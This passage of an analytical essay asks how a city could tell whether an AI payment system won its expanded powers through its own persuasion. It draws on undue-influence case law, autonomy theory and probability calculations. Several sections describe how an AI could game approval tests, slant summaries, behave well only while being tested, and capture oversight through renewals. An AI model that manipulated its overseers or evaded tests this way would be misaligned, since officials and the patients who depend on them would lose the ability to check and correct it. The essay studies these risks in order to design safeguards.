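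*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggests another reason, based on experiments by Tomaino and Jung. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who took the opposite view. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing, because they assumed an AI's position was fixed. Arguing makes people produce reasons for their own view, which strengthens it.

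The AI label's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. According to Tomaino, the advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. This explanation therefore applies better to members who chatted with the system than to those who only read its briefings.

Other evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* reports that people who believed they were debating an AI shifted their opinions more. But that belief was their own guess, and being persuaded may have affected it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study in which knowing that their partner was an AI made no difference.

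If Tomaino is right, the city should encourage members to argue with the system from the start. Waiting until just before the second vote could backfire, because by then many members would be defending a yes vote. An official who presents the log in person may provoke them into producing new reasons for that vote, so a written disclosure may be safer.

### The member whom the history no longer troubles

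Suppose a member reads the whole log and is unconcerned. The member says that the briefings left out three payments, but that every briefing leaves something out and the system was right about what mattered. The member may have weighed the evidence sensibly, or may be judging the briefings by a standard absorbed from the system.

Williams saw that almost any belief will pass if people judge its history by everything they currently believe, but that if they use an outsider's standards, the test only repeats the outsider's opinion. He therefore has people start from their own beliefs and question them in stages, and he notes that this questioning often begins with an outside influence.

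Critics of autonomy theories raise a similar objection, that people's reflection may be as tainted as the view they are reflecting on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply by adding conditions, such as that the reflection itself be free of distortion or have an acceptable history. But then somebody has to check whether the reflection meets those conditions. Very few people would fail a minimal condition, that nothing prevents them from reflecting altogether. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that even the victims of oppression whom philosophers usually imagine are prevented from reflecting altogether. Assembly members who argue with colleagues every day surely meet the minimal condition, so by that standard the untroubled member's view is their own. Energised Diana would also meet it, and many people would think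 she should.

The city can learn more from a member's shrug by first asking members to judge a similar case. Before seeing their own logs, they could read about a hospital board that voted on raising its finance director's spending limit, relying on a paper that the director wrote and that left out three serious errors. A member who says the board should vote again but sees no problem in the assembly's own case may have a good explanation, such as having checked the ledger. Otherwise, the member has not applied their own standard to the assembly. This test will not work if the system has also changed what members expect of finance directors.

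### The member who recoils from a sound view

Another member gave a well-received speech about payments going astray on the last working day of the month. The log shows that the idea and the best line came from a conversation with the system. The auditor has confirmed the pattern. The member is mortified and votes no.

Williams's test does not require this, because the claim no longer rests only on the system's influence. The auditor's check supports it too. The test also concerns what people would do if they properly understood where their belief came from, and someone who treats an embarrassing source as proof of error does not properly understand it. On Christman's account, the question is whether the member would still disown the view once the embarrassment had passed.

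However, the city should be slow to dismiss the reaction as emotional. Critics quoted in the same encyclopedia entry complain that some accounts of autonomy treat people as coldly rational, when their commitments often rest on emotion. The member may have realised that they do not want to govern by repeating what a machine told them, which is a reason to vote no even if the pattern is real. The city can ask members which of their reasons seem weaker after reading the log, and hold the vote once they are calmer. It cannot overrule a no vote because it finds the explanation unconvincing, but an inquiry should not treat that vote as evidence that the original argument was bad.

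### What a changed vote shows

If support for the motion falls from 62 votes to 36 once members learn how the approval came about, the assembly no longer approves of the system's authority. That matters whatever would have happened without the briefings, but it does not prove that the first approval was influence-dependent. Someone who favoured automation before the first briefing might switch to no out of anger at the flattery, even though they would have voted yes without any AI.

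An unchanged vote has more possible explanations. Members may have good reasons of their own, may be unable to disregard what they learned, may not want to admit a mistake, or may not have read the log.

Changing a yes vote after disclosure is stronger evidence about what the vote rested on than keeping it, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a member's yes vote rested on the briefings alone. After disclosure, 40% of members whose votes rested on the briefings alone change them, compared with 5% of members who had sufficient reasons of their own. If a member changes their vote, the probability that their first vote rested on the briefings alone rises to 89%. If they keep it, the probability falls only to 39%.

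The hard cases weaken the evidence further. If embarrassment leads 20% of the members with good reasons to change their votes, a changed vote raises the probability that a member relied on the briefings alone from 50% to only 67%. If instead the briefings were so persuasive that only 10% of the members who relied on them alone change their votes, an unchanged vote lowers that probability from 50% to 49%.

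## Who must prove what when the tests are inconclusive

A test that shifts the odds only from 50% to 49% does not settle what the city assembly should do, but the AI system must either keep moving the hospitals' money or stop. The city therefore needs a rule for when nobody can show whether the approval depended on the system's influence. English judges have faced a similar problem for more than two hundred years, in disputes over gifts and guarantees that people made under the influence of someone they trusted.

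### Undue influence in English law

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals together in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). In each case a wife had put up her home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said she had signed under his undue influence. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, explained that a court looks at how a person's intention came about. Even if a wife fully intended to sign, the court can release her if her husband produced that intention by abusing his influence.

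Normally, whoever alleges undue influence has to prove it. But direct proof is rare, and two facts together will usually do instead:

1. One party trusted the other to look after their affairs, or the other had gained some ascendancy over them.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as affection or gratitude do not readily account for it.

Once a court has both facts, it may infer undue influence unless the party that gained produces evidence against it. Lawyers call this a shift in the evidential burden. The person who complains must still prove undue influence on the evidence as a whole.

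The second fact limits when the rule applies. Lord Nicholls observed that without it, courts would have to presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. He also held that the worse the transaction is for the trusting party, the stronger the explanation must be.

The Court of Appeal applied the rule strictly in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002). Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, gave £297,005 to a neighbour who looked after him. This was almost 92% of his liquid assets, and cashing in the investments exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000. The trial judge accepted that the gift was Pritler's own idea. The Court of Appeal still set it aside because the neighbour had never told him how much he was giving and nobody had advised him, and it did not need to find that she had pressed him. The judges relied on older decisions in which courts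 required proof that a person had not used their influence, because the circumstances made it impossible to prove that the person had.

These judgments give different reasons for shifting the burden. Lord Nicholls treats the two facts as evidence that someone probably abused their influence. The judges in *Hammond* also treat the shift as a protection that public policy requires, even if the person who gained did nothing wrong. A city that adopts the first reason needs grounds to think that trust in an AI adviser, followed by a surprising grant of power, usually points to improper influence. If it adopts the second, it needs only to show that such influence is a serious risk and that guarding against it has few drawbacks.

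English law also has a different rule for wills, where the challenger has to prove undue influence. The Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* says this is too difficult because the influence often happens in private, and proposes letting courts infer it from reasonable grounds for suspicion. *Modernising wills*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that the evidential burden would then pass to the person defending the will. Lawmakers therefore choose which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and they can change that choice.

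### What independent advice can repair

The party that gained usually rebuts the presumption by showing that the other person had independent advice. Allen (2022) examines the leading case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave money and railway stock she had inherited to the sisterhood's head. A rule of the sisterhood barred her from seeking outside advice without the head's consent. She left in 1879 and sued to recover the gifts in 1885.

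The trial judge found for the sisterhood because Miss Allcard had known about the vows when she joined and her brother, a barrister, had advised her. The Court of Appeal looked instead at her position in 1874, when she gave the stock that was still in dispute. By then she could not freely consult outsiders, and the sisterhood could not show that she had acted independently, although nobody had put undue pressure on her and its head had not spent the gifts on herself. Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited six years after leaving to sue.

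The city's assembly may have freely chosen to take the AI's briefings, but on the Court of Appeal's reasoning, that choice does not show that members were still independent when they voted six months later. The timing of advice matters for the same reason. An auditor who spoke to members before the first briefing would be in much the same position as the barrister brother.

Advice can also fail even when it comes at the right time. Lord Nicholls noted that people may understand a transaction perfectly and still be acting under someone's influence. Lawyers for the wives in *Etridge* went further, saying that the advice their clients had received was a charade and that the banks knew it. The judges responded by setting minimum standards. A solicitor must see the wife without her husband, explain in plain language what she could lose, tell her that the decision is hers and ask whether she wants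 to go ahead. The bank must give the solicitor the financial details.

However, the judges refused to make solicitors certify that the husband had not exerted undue influence. Lord Nicholls thought such an inquiry would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive, and disproportionate because probably only a few wives had been wronged. Banks must therefore take steps that make improper influence less likely, but they do not have to find out whether it occurred.

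In *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must take these steps whenever more than a trivial part of a couple's joint loan goes to pay one partner's debts. In that case, £39,500 out of £384,000 was enough. The court rejected a lower court's view that lenders should weigh each loan as a whole, reasoning that lenders are badly placed to assess the risk in each relationship and that the steps cost little. A city could likewise require a briefing from the auditor, with no AI involved, before any vote to widen the system's powers, however harmless the motion looks.

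### What carries over to an AI adviser

The two facts in *Etridge* fit the assembly fairly well. Members relied on the system to tell them how hospital payments were going, then gave up human sign-off in favour of the system that advised them. That change calls for an explanation, whereas a slightly higher cap on small payments would not. The case for shifting the burden of proof may even be stronger here than it is for a husband, because a couple's conversations at home leave no record, whereas the system's maker can log every briefing and conversation. If the maker withholds logs it has, the city can fairly count that against it.

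Other parts of the law carry over badly. The doctrine deals with private gifts and contracts, in which the person who was influenced usually bears the loss, but if the assembly makes a mistake, hospital patients bear much of the loss. A court can order a neighbour to return money, but it cannot undo a year of payments that arrived late or went to the wrong hospital. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as "a fetter placed upon the conscience of the recipient". An AI system may have no conscience and has no property to return, so the duty to explain has to fall on its maker or on the officials who proposed the motion.

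Judges also had a fairly clear idea of an outsider's advice, such as that of a solicitor who has never met the husband and does not share his outlook. But an auditor who uses a chatbot to prepare a report may well share some of the system's slant. In an assembly, then, "independent" has to apply to the auditor's sources and tools as well as the auditor.

### What a pass is worth

Legal presumptions say who must produce evidence, but the city still has to decide how much its evidence is worth. Suppose that, before any test, an approval is as likely to be independent of the AI's influence as to depend on it. A test passes 90% of independent approvals and 30% of influence-dependent ones. If the approval passes, the probability that it is independent is

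(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

Now suppose that the AI can shape its influence to suit the test, so that 80% of influence-dependent approvals pass:

| Influence-dependent approvals that pass | Probability of independence after a pass | Probability of independence after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

At 80%, the city learns almost nothing from a pass, although the test looks the same as before and independent approvals still pass as often. A fail is more informative, because an approval that fails is still twice as likely to be dependent as independent. At 90%, neither result is informative.

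An AI that expects a test can raise its chance of passing in several ways. Before a tracking test, it could start persuading members before anyone records their views. Before a removal test, it could supply several arguments that would each be enough on their own, or encourage officials to repeat its arguments as their own. Before a disclosure test, it could tell members that every briefing leaves something out, so that they are no longer shocked when the auditor lists the omissions. It could also contaminate the comparison panel by reaching its members through the press.

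The AI doesn't have to plan any of this. If its maker keeps the versions whose approvals pass the tests and drops the rest, the remaining versions will tend to influence people in ways the tests miss. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts such influence as persuasion, even when the optimisation happens a level above the AI, as when training makes a model flatter its users.

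### Hiding the test from the AI

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a related problem mathematically. Someone wants to deploy an AI that may be misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with theirs. If a misaligned AI can tell a test from the real task, it behaves well until it has passed and then pursues its own aims, so the test is useless. The proposed remedy is to make the tests look exactly like the real task and wipe the AI's memory between them, so that it can't tell whether it is being tested.

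A misaligned AI now has a dilemma. Behaving badly in a test means losing the chance of deployment, while behaving well in the real task wastes it. Using the payoffs in the model, suppose the AI gains 4 if it behaves badly once deployed, loses 1 if it behaves well once deployed, and gets nothing if nobody deploys it. It behaves well with probability γ each time, and the tester deploys it only if it behaves well in all *N* tests. Its expected payoff is

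γᴺ × (4(1 − γ) − γ),

which is highest when γ = 4*N* / (5(*N* + 1)). With one test, the AI behaves well 40% of the time and so passes 40% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well 73% of the time, but the chance that it passes all ten is only 4%. An AI that shares the tester's aims always passes.

Chen and colleagues also show that the method can still screen out misaligned AIs that pick up partial clues about whether a task is real. Randomizing the number of tests is another way to create uncertainty, but it works only if the tester can commit to it, because it sometimes means deploying an AI without testing it.

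The city can borrow parts of this model. It could ask the system for briefings on twenty motions and, once they are written, draw lots to decide which ones the auditor will examine. It could also have the system assess a proposal to give the same powers to an unnamed product, and compare the result with what it wrote about itself. But the model was designed to test an AI's behaviour, and testing an approval involves finding out what influenced people. The city can reset a copy of the AI between tests, but the members of its only assembly will remember the briefings they have read.

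### When AI helps to run the test

Testing an approval takes a lot of work, and a city might well use AI to write the survey questions, match the panel to the assembly or sort thousands of logged conversations. Each of these jobs gives the AI some control over the result. It could use that control without falsifying anything, for example by choosing which true experiments to carry out, a method on Linch's list of ways to persuade.

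Suppose the city will keep an approval if it is at least 60% sure that the approval was independent. The test in the earlier example passes 60% of all approvals, and a pass makes the city 75% sure. To preserve more approvals, an AI could recommend a more lenient test that passes every independent approval and 66% of the influence-dependent ones. A pass would then make the city just over 60% sure, so it would keep the 83% of approvals that passed. More than twice as many influence-dependent approvals would survive as under the earlier test, even though the city had interpreted every result correctly.

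An AI could also slant the results when interpreting them. If asked to summarise the baselines for the hospital motion, it could truthfully report the 56 votes with the auditor's version of the briefings and leave out the 47 with the officials' old reports. People with no stake in the result should therefore choose the test, publish the pass mark and write the summary. Using AI for the arithmetic in between is much less risky, because someone else can repeat the calculations.

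### Four tests that rely on the same people

Running all four tests seems like a good safeguard. Assume that half of all approvals are independent, and that each test passes 90% of those and 30% of influence-dependent ones. If the tests' errors are unrelated, an approval that passes all four is about 99% likely to be independent.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason to doubt that the errors would be unrelated. Rost argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. This comparability helps legislators oversee central banks, for example. They may find a bank's reasoning hard to follow, but they can question and replace its governors, so if one check is weak, the others still work. All of these checks depend on legislators being able to judge the bank's performance independently. If an AI's abilities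 far exceed those of its overseers, they can no longer judge its performance this way, and the checks weaken together. Rost adds that such an AI could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge its record.

The same thing could happen to the four tests, because city staff have to write a balanced fact sheet for the comparison panel, decide which way each logged conversation leaned, check the system's arguments and notice what it left out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system has become too capable for staff to do these tasks reliably, and that approvals that depend on its influence would then pass every test as often as independent ones. An approval that passes all four tests is then only 83% likely to be independent. No number of additional tests of the same kind could raise that figure above 83.3%, because they could never rule out that 20% chance.

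Rost's argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, and critics could reply that the argument's standards come from democratic theory and were bound to count against a ruler nobody understands. Rost answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. For the hospital payments, a better reply to Rost is that some checks require very little understanding of the system. A bank statement shows whether a hospital received its money, however clever the system is. The city gains more from one such check than from a fifth panel that relies on the same staff. But bank statements cannot show why a member voted yes, so Rost's problem affects the tests of influence most.

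### If the approval stands unless someone proves dependence

What should happen while doubt remains depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the approval is sound, *K* the harm of keeping an approval that should have fallen, and *C* the harm of cancelling one that should have stood. Keeping it does less expected harm if

(1 − *p*) × *K* < *p* × *C*.

If there is a 75% chance that the approval is sound, meaning free of the kind of influence the assembly objects to, the city should keep it unless wrongly keeping it would be more than three times as harmful as wrongly cancelling it. If the chance is 53%, the limit is about 1.1 times.

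A city could let every approval stand until a challenger proves dependence. This follows the general legal rule that whoever alleges a wrong must prove it, and it respects what the members did. It also lets hospitals and suppliers rely on the approvals. Lord Nicholls stressed that banks would stop lending against family homes if they could not trust a wife's signature, and a city could hardly reorganise its payments around a vote that any opponent could suspend by asking for another test. This approach also satisfies the parity objection, because it treats AI like human persuaders.

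This rule rewards whoever leaves the least evidence, which gives the system's maker a reason to keep poor logs. The 64% chance that the motion would have failed without the briefings is not proof, so a system that had probably won its powers by influence would keep them.

### If the approval fails unless someone proves independence

The opposite rule gives the maker a reason to keep good logs and to set aside an uninfluenced group before the first briefing, when this is easy. It suits powers that nobody could take back, because *K* may be very large for them. The judges in *Hammond* reasoned similarly when they required proof that a carer had not used her influence over a man who depended on her.

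But the proof may not exist, because a city that recorded nothing beforehand cannot do so later, and almost every possible panel has already been exposed to AI. Requiring more tests also causes more sound approvals to fail. If an approval must pass all four tests, and each test wrongly fails 10% of independent approvals, then 34% of them will fail, assuming the tests' errors are unrelated.

Refusing approval also harms people. If automation really cuts payment times from nine days to two, every hospital waits an extra week for its money while the city looks for proof, and patients who had no part in persuading anyone suffer. The old arrangement doesn't have to pass any test, although officials who wanted to keep their sign-off authority may have lobbied just as hard for it. Testing only one side's influence biases the decision towards whatever existed before.

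### If the approval is limited and revocable while doubt lasts

The city could compromise by granting a reduced form of the power. It could cap the size of automatic payments, let a named official stop them at any time, and make the approval expire after a year unless the assembly renews it. Hospitals would get some of the benefit, a mistaken approval would do less harm, and the city would have time to gather better evidence. Rost includes periodic reauthorisation and a human override in the arrangement the paper examines, and describes a precedent from ancient Rome, which could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months.

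The weakness of this approach is that the system can influence the renewals too, and by then it may have more ways to do so. It controls payments, produces the records of how they went, and has had another year of conversations with members. Suppose the original approval was a mistake, and that at each yearly vote the assembly has a 40% chance of noticing and ending it. After five votes, the chance that the system still has its powers is 8%. If the system's influence cuts the assembly's yearly chance to 10%, the chance that it still has its powers rises to 59%.

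Power can also grow through renewals that each look reasonable. Rost describes legislatures that see a system perform well and vote properly to hand it one new field after another, until little is left for anyone else to decide. Crises speed this up, because people tend to ratify afterwards whatever worked. Rost also points out that a formal override is not enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use it. The right to revoke, for example, means little once the staff who used to make the payments have left.

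The city can make renewals harder to capture:

- The approval lapses if the assembly does nothing, so supporters have to make the case again each time.
- The system writes no briefings about its own renewal, and the auditor takes its record from the hospitals' bank statements.
- Members vote on renewing existing powers and on adding new ones at separate meetings, with stricter evidence for new ones.
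- Officials continue to make a tenth of the payments by hand, chosen at random, which preserves their skills and gives the auditor something to compare the system with.
- The time limit for challenging an approval does not run while the system is still advising the members.

The last condition comes from *Allcard*. The Court of Appeal counted Miss Allcard's six years of delay from the day she left the sisterhood, when she was free to take advice. By the same reasoning, an assembly's delay would not start to count while it still reads the system's briefings.

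These conditions cost money, and a tight cap can keep the city from learning how the system would handle large payments. They are probably still worthwhile for hospital payments, because a mistake costs a limited amount and the city can go back to signatures. They make little sense for a minor extension, such as letting the system correct misspelt account names, where the approval can stand. They also wouldn't help with a power that the city can't grant for a year and then withdraw. If the motion also let the system decide who may see the payment records, the assembly might never learn that it had a reason to revoke, so the city should ask for proof of independence before the vote.
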